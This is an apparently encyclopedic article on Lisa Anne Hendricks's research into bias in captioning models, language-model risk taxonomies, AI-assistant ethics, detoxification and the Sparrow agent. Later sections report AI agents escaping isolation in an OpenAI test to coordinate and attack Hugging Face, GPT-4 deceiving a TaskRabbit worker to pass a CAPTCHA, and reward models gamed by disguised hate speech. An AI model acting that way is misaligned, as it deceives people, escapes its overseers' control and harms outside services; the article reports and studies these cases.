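# Lisa Anne Hendricks on the harms of language models and the ethics of AI assistants

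## Hendricks's career and her experiments on models that describe images

Lisa Anne Hendricks is a computer scientist who studies the harms that language models and related systems can cause and how to test for them. She first worked on models that write sentences about pictures, then turned to models that write text in the early 2020s. Most of her papers since then have been collective work from DeepMind, the AI laboratory now called Google DeepMind. They present a taxonomy of harm (an ordered list of the ways a technology may hurt people), the dialogue agent Sparrow, and several test sets.

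A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text. A vision-language model handles both images and text, and one that describes images is called a captioning model. Training changes a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Whoever writes the loss decides what counts as a mistake, and much of Hendricks's early work consists of writing better losses.

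Hendricks earned a degree in electrical engineering in 2013 from Rice University, where she worked on carbon nanotubes and lensless cameras. She then completed a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2019 under the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell, and joined DeepMind's language team in London that autumn. Her CV lists the DeepMind post as current, but its newest entries date from 2021. Her page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, names no employer. Its latest entry is a 2025 paper on cultural expectations in generated images.

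Hendricks's own contribution is clearest in her experiments on models that describe images. Papers in this field can have dozens of authors. By convention the first author did most of the work, the last often supervised it, and asterisks mark people who contributed equally. Hendricks is first of six authors on the 2016 bird study described below and first of two on the 2021 verb study. She shares first place with Kaylee Burns on the 2018 gender study, and the order of their names, alphabetical in the paper and reversed on her CV, does not indicate who did more. Her share of the later work is harder to determine. ML Anthology's *Hendricks, Lisa Anne*, a list of her machine-learning papers, puts her last of twelve authors on a 2025 dataset of sensitive historical images. In *Towards Rigorous Benchmarking and Mitigation of Harm in Language Models*, a talk to a London reading group, Hendricks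 (2023) put asterisks beside the first four names on the Sparrow paper, and hers is not one of them. Findings in a paper like that belong to all its authors together, unless the paper records who did what.

### Birds, and reasons for naming them

A program that names the bird in a photograph normally gives only a label. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a model that also gives a reason, such as that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The reason has to fit the photograph and also distinguish the species from others. An ordinary caption might mention a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which describes both the grebe and a Laysan albatross.

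The training loss has one term for each demand. The first, the relevance loss, falls as the model assigns higher probability to each next word of a description that a person wrote for that photograph. For the second, the model writes a sentence of its own and passes it to a separate classifier, which receives the sentence but not the picture and estimates the species. The probability that this classifier gives to the right species is the reward. Training minimises

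loss = relevance loss − λ × E[ p(species | sentence) ]

where E is the average over the sentences the model might write and λ sets how much the reward counts. Choosing words is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual calculus of training cannot pass through it. The authors used a standard way round this, called REINFORCE: sample a sentence, then raise its probability in proportion to the reward it earned. Suppose "this is a black bird" leads the classifier to give the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.05, and a version that adds the red eye leads it to 0.6. The second sentence then gets twelve times the weight in training.

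The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human descriptions each. On CIDEr, a standard score for overlap with the human descriptions, a plain captioning model reached 42.0 and the full model 56.7. Adding only the species label raised the plain model's score to 44.7, and adding only the reward raised it to 51.9. The models were much closer when two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five models for 91 photographs. The full model came first with an average rank of 2.78, against an average of 3.0 across all five. A model that received the species name but not the picture came second with 2.92.

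That runner-up illustrates a limit that Hendricks and her colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish introspection, which explains how the model reached its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. Their system produces justifications. One network picks the species, and a second network receives the label and writes a sentence to suit it. When they gave the model a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head. Such a sentence can help a bird watcher check a label against the photograph, but the model would justify a wrong label just as confidently, and an auditor couldn't use the sentence to find out why the classifier went wrong.

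Hendricks and three co-authors addressed the problem of invented features in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) by training another model to check whether a phrase matches anything in the image. For captions in general, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced CHAIR in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). CHAIR measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image and the share of captions that mention at least one such object. On a standard test set, the second figure ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across models. Models that invented more objects tended to make errors that a text-only model would also make. Researchers still used CHAIR in 2026, for instance in *Not Blind but Silenced*.

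### Gender words in captions

A captioning model that mentions an absent bench because certain words usually go together can get a person's gender wrong for the same reason. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, studied this in MSCOCO, a widely used collection of photographs with five human captions each. The images they drew from it show about three men for every woman, and captioning models exaggerated the imbalance. Of the human captions that mentioned a person with a motorcycle, 40% used a male word, compared with 81% of an ordinary model's captions. For umbrellas, 40% of the human captions used a female word, compared with 64% of the model's.

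Their remedy, a model called Equalizer, rests on a simple idea: the word "woman" or "man" should depend on the person in the picture and not on the kitchen or the snowboard. MSCOCO comes with outlines of the people in each photograph, so the authors could paint the person out. On these masked images the Appearance Confusion Loss penalises any preference between the two words:

confusion = | p(woman) − p(man) |

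On the untouched photograph of a woman, the Confident Loss penalises the ratio

p(man) / ( p(woman) + ε )

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a photograph of a man the ratio is the other way up. Both penalties apply only at the places where the human caption has a gendered word. The total is the ordinary captioning loss, plus ten times the first penalty, plus the second.

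In the authors' example, the model is given a photograph of a woman and assigns 0.2 to "man", 0.5 to "woman" and 0.3 to "person". The Confident Loss is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is low. If the values for "man" and "woman" were swapped, it would be 2.5. Values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.86 would also give 0.4, so this term allows the model to write "person". If the original values came from the masked version of the photograph, the confusion penalty would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and it would reach zero only if "man" and "woman" were equally likely.

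In the results below, an error is a caption that uses "man" for a woman or "woman" for a man. Neutral words don't count. The balanced test set has 500 images of women and 500 of men. The last column shows how far the woman-to-man ratio in the model's captions is from the ratio in the human captions.

| Model | Error, original mix | Error, balanced set | Ratio gap, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
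| Ordinary model, fine-tuned | 12.83% | 19.30% | 0.51 |
| Women and men equally frequent in training | 12.85% | 18.30% | 0.47 |
| Tenfold weight on gender words | 13.56% | 16.30% | 0.35 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 9.62% | 13.90% | 0.40 |
| Confident Loss only | 7.57% | 10.10% | 0.26 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 7.02% | 8.10% | 0.13 |

Balancing the number of men and women in the training data had almost no effect. Hendricks and her coauthors suggest this is because women still appeared with some objects, such as umbrellas, more often than men did.

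Because "person" never counts as an error, a model could score well by avoiding gendered words, and Equalizer's results by gender show some of this. For women, wrong words fell from 34.1% of captions to 13.0%, and correct ones rose from 46.3% to 57.4%. For men, the error rate barely changed (4.2% to 4.6%), but correct words dropped from 75.1% to 59.0% as neutral ones replaced them. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the caption is for. Burns and colleagues regard it as caution, and they point out that Equalizer's outcomes for women and men are the most alike of any model they tested. The new loss functions did not remove the influence of context. When the person was painted out of the image, Equalizer still produced about two male captions for every female one.

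Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, tested how well a classifier could identify a person's gender from Equalizer's captions once the gender words were masked. Their score is the classifier's average confidence across all captions, with wrong guesses counted as zero. Captions with no clues to gender would score 25 out of 100, because the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of one half. Human captions scored 39.5, the baseline model's 46.7 and Equalizer's 51.3. Subtracting the human score, which reflects the clues already present in people's wording, leaves the bias that each model adds. This was 7.2 for the baseline and 11.8 for Equalizer, the highest of the nine models compared. Equalizer did reduce gender errors in the same tests, from 12.9% to 7.7%, which supports the original result.

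Both can be true because the 2018 losses act on a single word. Hirota and colleagues suggest that training a model to get this word right pushes it towards other words that usually appear with it, whether or not the picture supports them. They also found that much of the bias lies in the language side of captioning. In two other models, captions still revealed gender well above the neutral level after they hid both the person and the most gender-linked object in the picture. A loss that redirects the model towards the right pixels does not address that part of the bias.

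Burns and colleagues had also looked beyond the gender word. They counted how often 80 kinds of object appeared with each gender and found that Equalizer was closer than its baseline to human captions for men and about as close for women. But a count of objects misses verbs, adjectives and clothing, all of which the later classifier could use. By an older measure, also based on counts, Equalizer adds slightly less bias than its baseline (5.08 against 6.07). Equalizer names women correctly more often, but in the later result the rest of its captions are more stereotyped. That result holds for three ways of encoding the captions, and it is the better guide to stereotyping in the sentence as a whole.

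### Verbs

By 2021 the field had moved to larger vision-language models that learn from millions of images with text. They did well on the usual benchmarks, but a model can match many images to sentences using only the nouns. For example, a photograph that shows a girl and some grass probably goes with a sentence that mentions both. In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) designed a test that models can't pass by recognizing nouns alone.

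Each sentence in SVO-Probes comes with one image that matches it and another that differs in a single respect. For a girl lying on grass, the second image might show a girl sitting on grass (a different verb), a puppy lying on grass (a different subject) or a girl lying on a beach (a different object). Hendricks and her co-author took 421 verbs, found pictures through image search, and kept a pair of pictures only if at least two of three annotators agreed that the sentence fitted one and not the other. The set has more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs. The model has to label each of these as matching or not, without further training, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

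| What differs in the mismatched image | Average accuracy | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 67.0% | 94.4% | 39.5% |
| Verb | 60.8% | 93.8% | 27.8% |
| Object | 73.4% | 94.4% | 52.4% |

These figures are for the base model, and the last column matters most. The model tended to call pairs a match: it accepted about 65% of mismatched pairs and caught little more than a quarter of those where only the verb was wrong. Verbs were hardest for all seven variants tested, and the order of difficulty was the same whether the word combinations were rare or common in the training data. That data was part of the cause, because the base model had learned from about three million web images whose captions often fit loosely. A version trained on the smaller MSCOCO dataset, where people had written the captions for the purpose, caught 55.5% of the wrong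 verbs but also rejected more of the true matches.

Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, used the same images to dispute the conclusion. They argued that a yes-or-no verdict on a whole sentence is too crude a test, so they hid the verb and asked four models of the same generation to fill it in. The right verb was among the first five suggestions about 74% of the time, and they concluded that these models understand verbs better than Hendricks and Nematzadeh had thought. Their own control weakens that conclusion. With the entire image hidden, the models still supplied the verb in 60% to 63% of cases, since few verbs fit a sentence like "A girl ___ on grass". Seeing the image added only 11 to 15 percentage points.

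They also reported that the matching test gives accuracies below chance, and that one model scores higher when it gets no image. Both results come from averaging over a set with twice as many mismatched pairs as matching ones. If the two kinds count equally, as they did in 2021, that model scores about 58% with the image and 52% without it. Noticing a wrong verb is a different ability from filling in a plausible one, and the 2021 finding about noticing wrong verbs stands for the models of its time. Researchers have continued to use the test set, for example in *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025).

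### Current models, and the distance from test to harm

None of these percentages describes a system that people use today. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% under a stricter standard, which required four correct answers in a row on each of four close variants of a question.

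Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, chiefly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra computation before answering hardly helped on visual tasks. It raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 66.8% to 69.9% on those tasks, but from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic ones. People, unlike the models, did best on the visual questions. The authors chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger collection of visual questions that people can solve, leaves more room for improvement, as the best of eight models got 65.6% right when allowed three tries at each. Neither set has results for verbs, so it is unclear how far models have overcome the weakness found in 2021. The close variants that Kelly and colleagues use follow the reasoning behind SVO-Probes,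 which is that a correct answer means little unless the model can also answer a slightly changed version of the question.

Experiments like these are strong because they hold so much fixed. Equalizer and its baseline use the same images, architecture and length of training, so the fall in gender errors must come from the new loss terms. The two pictures in a verb pair differ, as nearly as possible, only in the verb. Even a single model is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that balanced training data will cure biased captions.

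The harm a wrong caption does depends on who reads it and what they do next. The 2018 study measured how often captions had the wrong gender word, but it did not measure either of these. Its gender labels came from strangers' descriptions of the photographs, and nobody asked the people in them. A blind reader who hears "man" for a picture of her sister can correct the mistake. If a picture archive files women snowboarders under "man", people searching for women won't find them, and nobody may notice. The word "person" might suit the blind reader, but it would still make the women hard to find in the archive. Burns and colleagues also note that their own model can rely on clothing such as dresses to choose the gender word, and they accept that this may be wrong for some applications.

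A good score is also weaker evidence than a bad one. The 34% error rate for women revealed a fault in the ordinary captioning model. Equalizer lowered that rate to 13%, but this did not prove it was fair. The 2022 test, which covered all the other words in the captions, found Equalizer's more stereotyped than the baseline's.

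## Conceptual analysis of the risks of language models and AI assistants

From autumn 2020 to summer 2021, Hendricks was part of a large group at DeepMind that studied what harm language models might do once large numbers of people used them. Her caption studies had each begun with a fault that she and her co-authors could count, but counting could not answer this question. Only a few research groups and developers had direct access to such models at the time, so the group reasoned from how the models work and from what had already gone wrong with older technology, such as voice assistants and recommender systems. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) presents the results. Hendricks is listed nineteenth of its 23 authors.

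### Twenty-one risks in six areas

Hendricks and her co-authors collected possible risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, linguistics and the social study of technology. They also used news stories and reports by civil-society organisations, and added some risks from their own experience. They sorted the resulting 21 risks into six areas. They labelled a risk "observed" if it was already well documented and needed a remedy, and "anticipated" if it needed more analysis to establish how likely it was and when it would matter.

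| Area | One concrete risk | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model defines a family as a married man and woman with children | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | A model gives out a private person's address and phone number | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | A model tells someone with the symptoms of an aneurysm that it is probably a hangover | 3 | 0 |
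| Malicious uses | A fraudster has a model write as a relative to get someone's bank details | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | An anxious user relies on a chatbot that poses as a qualified therapist | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | A model writes stories that replace an author's work without infringing copyright | 2 | 2 |

The labels describe the state of the evidence, not how bad a harm would be, and an anticipated risk could easily turn out worse than an observed one.

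Much of the report consists of arguments about causes, and the one on misinformation is typical. A language model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence is not always true. Removing every falsehood from the training text would not fix this, because a model that has read only "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still find "Leila owns a cat" fairly probable. The report concludes that larger models alone would not fully solve the problem.

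They also suggested that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one which is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the better one. The worse model makes fifty times as many mistakes, so the better one does more harm only if people act on its answers unchecked more than fifty times as often, or if they trust it with decisions where a mistake does far more damage. Either is possible, but only a study of real users could show it, and Hendricks and her co-authors had none to cite for models of this kind.

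### Leaked private data, from cause to remedy

Weidinger and colleagues ask where each risk begins in the making or use of a model, which they call its point of origin. Leaks of private data begin in the training text, which developers collect from the web. It includes phone numbers and addresses, often posted by someone other than their owner. A model can memorise such passages and later reproduce them. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 0.1% of the samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, copied training text word for word. Some of those samples contained personal details, which the model produced without being tricked. Weidinger and colleagues also cite Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Its maker faced a class-action lawsuit as a result.

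Developers can strip personal details from the text before training. During training, they can use differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much anyone can learn about a single person from the finished model. After training, they can restrict who may use the model and for what. Hendricks and her coauthors doubted that the first two would work well on such large amounts of text scraped from the web. Restricting use may therefore be the most practical remedy even though it is the furthest from the cause, and they warn against assuming that a problem is best fixed where it starts.

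Knowing the origin of a harm still matters, as a neighbouring entry on the list shows. A model may correctly guess a user's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in what other people have written, even if its training text contained nothing about that user. The user would experience much the same loss of privacy, but removing names and addresses from the data would not prevent it. Developers would have to stop the model from making certain kinds of inference, which a privacy test limited to finding copied text would not detect.

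### What the authors left out, and the 2022 revision

The report does not cover the benefits of language models, so it cannot be used to decide whether a given model is worth building. It also leaves out harms from making models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and risks specific to one application. It excludes models that combine language with images or robotics, which rules out the kind of system Hendricks had studied until then. It also excludes dangers that depend on capabilities several years away or on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and refers readers to the AI-safety literature for those.

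The same 23 people published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It gave more detail about their method. They had held workshops at DeepMind to anticipate possible risks, then searched the literature for gaps. They renamed two areas, changing "toxicity" to "hate speech" and the last area to "environmental and socioeconomic harms". They now set out the evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk, and treated the anticipated ones more briefly.

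They also merged some entries and split others. The abstract still mentions 21 risks, but the paper has headings for only 20. Two risks changed labels. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated.

### The forecasts and later events

The group's most clearly successful forecast concerned secrets other than personal data. In 2021 it had listed the leaking of sensitive information, such as trade secrets or security flaws, as an anticipated risk. The following year Weidinger and colleagues cited a real case in which Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, had given out working API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. The forecast was not very daring, because researchers already knew that models memorised phone numbers, and an API key is also a string of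 characters in the training text.

Disinformation is a weaker example of an observed risk than its new label suggests. The evidence in 2022 included a student's blog of fake articles, written by GPT-3, that made international headlines, and an experiment in which readers could not tell a model's fake news from a person's. Hendricks and her co-authors had already cited both in 2021, when they still called the risk anticipated. The change therefore had less to do with new events than with what counts as an observation. A loose standard requires only a demonstration that a model can write convincing propaganda, whereas a strict one would require a campaign that used a model and misled people. Counting how many risks changed labels will therefore make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

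The list accounts less well for a development outside its declared scope. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

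The nearest entry in the 2021 report is help with writing code for cyberattacks. The report classes this as a malicious use, which by definition involves a person who intends the harm, but no person set out to attack Hugging Face. For malicious uses, the 2022 paper mainly recommends that developers limit access to their models and monitor how people use them. These remedies do not fit either, because they guard against outsiders and this model was still inside the laboratory.

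Hendricks and her coauthors said plainly that they were leaving out distant capabilities, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. In 2021 they expected, at most, tools that would write simple working code with less and less human help. But a developer who used their list as a checklist five years later would have found no entry for a group of agents that attacks a real company while trying to pass a test.

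Later classifications have filled that gap. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere compiled *The AI Risk Repository* (2024, updated 2026) from earlier lists of risks. The repository sorts risks into seven domains, the first six of which correspond closely to the DeepMind areas. The seventh covers the safety failures of AI systems themselves, many of which the DeepMind group had excluded. The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. The Hugging Face attack fits this scheme as a harm that AI systems caused before release.

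Slattery and colleagues began with the criticism that many researchers have classified the risks of AI without coordination and in ways that are inconsistent with one another. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), for instance, groups effects by whether they fall on individuals, society or the living world. The same harm can therefore appear under different headings in two lists, and a regulator who wants to know whether one list covers everything in the other has to compare them entry by entry. The DeepMind group's two versions, only months apart, also differ on what has been observed.

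In both papers, the group answers that the taxonomy is a starting point for others to extend as evidence comes in. This deals well enough with missing entries, but it does less for the inconsistency and nothing for a more practical weakness. The list doesn't rank its risks by likelihood or severity, so it is good for finding gaps in a plan for testing a model but a poor guide to which gap to close first. The group acknowledges part of this, writing that tests existed for only some of the areas and that analysing a model is not enough without an agreed standard of what is safe enough. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a later paper with Hendricks as last author, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) concede that turning foresight about harms into rigorous tests is not straightforward.

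### From language models to assistants

Two years after the FAccT paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a report by 57 authors, applied the same kind of reasoning to systems that act as well as write. It deliberately included technology that did not yet exist. It argues that if developers wait until they are certain about the consequences, it will probably be too late to change much. It also acknowledges that it relies mostly on experts' foresight, a weakness the earlier report shares, and that experiments or the participation of affected people could correct the experts' blind spots.

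"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people can talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. In one example, an assistant books a restaurant by asking about cuisine and location, checking the user's calendar, searching the web, confirming the choice with the user and filling in the restaurant's form.

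The definition identifies an assistant by its function, so one that sends an email its user would never have wanted is still an assistant, but one that has malfunctioned. If the definition required a system to act as the user expects, this system would not count as an assistant, and a discussion of assistants' risks would leave out its failure. Hendricks and her coauthors also kept moral conditions out of the definition, so that people who disagree about what a good assistant would be can still discuss the same systems. They expect assistants to have only bounded autonomy, meaning that an assistant may choose the steps toward a goal the user sets.

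Hendricks wrote the third chapter, "Technical Foundations", with only one co-author, Verena Rieser, a specialist in dialogue systems, so it is much closer to her own work than the taxonomies are. She is not credited on the introduction or on the chapters before and after this one, which cover definitions and types of assistant.

The chapter explains how developers turn a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses) into an assistant. On its own, a language model of this kind only assigns a probability to every possible next word, such as "door" or "chair" after "Someone opened the...", and a separate procedure picks one. The simplest way to make it an assistant is prompting, in which the developer describes the desired behaviour in the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it on examples of good conversations.

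Developers can also ask people to judge conversations and use the judgements to train a reward model, which scores new answers. They can then discard answers with low scores, or use the scores to train the language model (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Alternatively, a model can judge the conversations using a written set of principles. None of these methods is fully reliable, and users still find prompts that get round the safety training.

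So far the system can only converse. To act, it needs tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a connection to other software. It may also take in images or send commands to a robot that moves objects on a table. The interface also matters. Hendricks and Rieser cite evidence that people are more likely to think of a system as human when they speak with it aloud, which is relevant to the 2021 worry about users who trust a chatbot too much.

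### A classifier fooled by its own clue

Most of these methods depend on a model that can tell good answers from bad ones, and Hendricks and Rieser use hate speech to show how such a model can fail. Text that names a religious or ethnic group is more often hateful than text that does not. A classifier may therefore learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate and flag harmless sentences, such as one where someone mentions their own religion.

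The second error follows when developers use the classifier as a reward model. Training then favours any output that scores well, including abuse that avoids naming its target group. An insult aimed at "those people down the road" might pass although any reader would know whom it meant. Training therefore improves the score without stopping the hate speech. The captioning model Equalizer had a similar problem, in that its gender words improved while the rest of its captions became more stereotyped.

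The chapter presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites studies that measured related side effects. In one, co-written by Hendricks, making a model less toxic also made it worse at modelling text about some groups.

### Planning ability, in 2024 and in 2026

Hendricks and Rieser judged that language models could do some planning and complex reasoning, but not "with full competency". Models did better on mathematical problems when a prompt told them to work step by step, and they could break a robot's task into smaller ones. Another example was a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, of whether an early version of GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model identified a service that solves such puzzles, but it couldn't open an account there because that required solving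 a CAPTCHA. With some hints from the researchers, it apparently deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, into solving one for it.

The deception supports another of the DeepMind group's warnings from 2021, that conversational agents might learn to deceive people in pursuit of a goal. The group's evidence then was an experiment in which two programs negotiated with each other. In the later test, GPT-4 deceived a real person, although researchers had helped to set up the situation.

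According to the chapter, the models of 2024 fell short of full competence because they needed examples or hints from humans. The Hugging Face agents no longer needed such help. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how one agent set up the message board and, as its computing budget ran down, handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The agents organised themselves, with the successor assigning jobs to the others and the group developing its own rules of management. The chapter's assessment was reasonable for its time, but it no longer describes the most capable models.

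The agents could plan and carry out long sequences of actions but did not stay within what the people who set the task expected, and the definition of an assistant requires both. Gabriel and colleagues had also worried about how assistants would deal with each other. The harm at Hugging Face came from agents that cooperated very well, whereas one of the paper's main examples was a failure to cooperate, in which each assistant seeks an advantage for its own user and everybody ends up worse off.

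Hendricks and Rieser were more cautious about the future than about the present. They warned that if planning emerged suddenly, as some abilities seem to when models grow, developers might not have time to make it safe. They therefore called for measurements that predict an ability before it arrives. They also noted that some researchers attribute the apparent jumps to coarse measurements and argue that finer ones would show steady progress. The Hugging Face attack came about two years after the chapter. It doesn't settle that dispute, but OpenAI's safeguards were not ready for it.

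## Experiments with human raters on toxic text and the Sparrow dialogue agent

Hendricks and Rieser's warning about hate-speech classifiers drew partly on an experiment that Hendricks had worked on three years earlier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a language model from writing toxic text and then checked how else the model had changed. Hendricks is sixth of the ten authors.

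Hendricks and her colleagues counted language as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. The definition comes from Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 to estimate the probability that it is toxic. They tried three ways to reduce toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They removed documents with high scores from the training text, leaving only 22% of it at the strictest setting. They let the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and kept one that a separate classifier rated as harmless. They also steered the model's internal state away from toxic text as it wrote.

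The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on the training text | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on the output | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The group then had people read samples of the output, with at least three raters for each text. On average, the raters agreed that the remedies had made the model less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that the classifier scored above 0.75 not to be toxic. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mainly train the model not to mention gay people.

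Filtering the training text had already made the models worse at predicting text by and about certain groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both. Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, and the original model had already predicted the former less well (5.53 against 4.77). Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same bias against African-American English at about the same time in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

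Welbl and colleagues also prove that the loss can hide a much worse bias. Suppose a filter on the output accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. No text can then become more than 1/ε times less likely than before, so for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) the loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99 out of 100 texts about women and none about men would raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05. That is tiny compared with 3.41, yet the model would almost never write about women. A large rise in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one does not rule it out.

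### Gopher and Chinchilla

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, credit Hendricks with helping to coordinate the analyses of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They also list her work on toxicity classification, bias and dialects, and on the documents that describe the model and its data. In the dialect test, larger models predicted both English dialects better, but the gap between the dialects did not close.

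She is also one of 22 authors on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Gopher's successor, Chinchilla. The main text does not describe her contribution. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, against Gopher's 300 billion. With the same amount of computing, it did better than Gopher on nearly every test. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though developers now often exceed it on purpose to get small models that are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Although Chinchilla was better at predicting text, its output was no less toxic than Gopher's, with an average toxicity score of 0.087 against 0.081.

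### How Sparrow learned from its raters

Chinchilla became the basis for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers questions and can search the web. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), Hendricks supervised the project jointly with Geoffrey Irving and Nat McAleese. She also helped choose Sparrow's rules, design the evaluations, handle the ethics of collecting data from people and analyse bias.

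The group began by writing 23 rules. Four require the agent to be helpful, for example by staying on topic. Another 18 forbid particular faults, including threats, insults, financial advice and pretending to be human. The last is a general rule against harmful statements. Many of the rules come from the 2021 taxonomy and from research on online abuse, and a legal expert helped with those on medical, legal and financial advice.

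The first version of the agent was Chinchilla with a sample conversation in its prompt. Paid raters then did two kinds of task. In one, they read an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, called adversarial probing, raters were given one rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then judged whether it had. For the rule on financial advice, a rater might ask a general question about pensions and then press the agent to name a share to buy.

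These judgements trained two kinds of reward model. The preference model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the raters' choices:

p(rater picks reply i) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

If two replies score 1 and 0, for instance, the model predicts that raters will pick the first 73% of the time. The rule model takes a conversation and one rule as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules.

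Sparrow uses both models to choose each answer, in a step called reranking. It drafts four replies without searching and four more that each draw on a different search result. The user sees the draft with the highest combined score. If that draft used a search result, the relevant passage appears beside it as evidence.

The same models supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training uses REINFORCE, as in Hendricks's 2016 bird study, but subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one, so that replies that score lower than predicted become less likely. The reward is the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. Another penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it could end up giving the same high-scoring reply to everything. Sparrow also plays the user in some of these conversations,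 so training can continue without a person. Raters then test the improved agent, and their new judgements are used to improve the reward models.

When the group rewarded preference alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the agent broke more rules. The agent broke rules least often when the group added the rule reward and adversarial conversations, and raters still clearly preferred this version to the original agent.

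### One broken rule among 23

The formula for reranking is

score = e^r / (e^r + e^m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

where r is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

Suppose a user asks how to invest some savings, and m is 0. One draft recommends a particular share. Raters would like it (r = 1), but it probably breaks the rule on financial advice, so its q for that rule is 0.1. The other explains the options in general terms and is a little duller (r = 0.5). Every other q, for both drafts, is 0.95. With three rules, the first draft's geometric mean is (0.1 × 0.95²)^(1/3), or 0.45. With 23 rules, it is (0.1 × 0.95²²)^(1/23), or 0.86.

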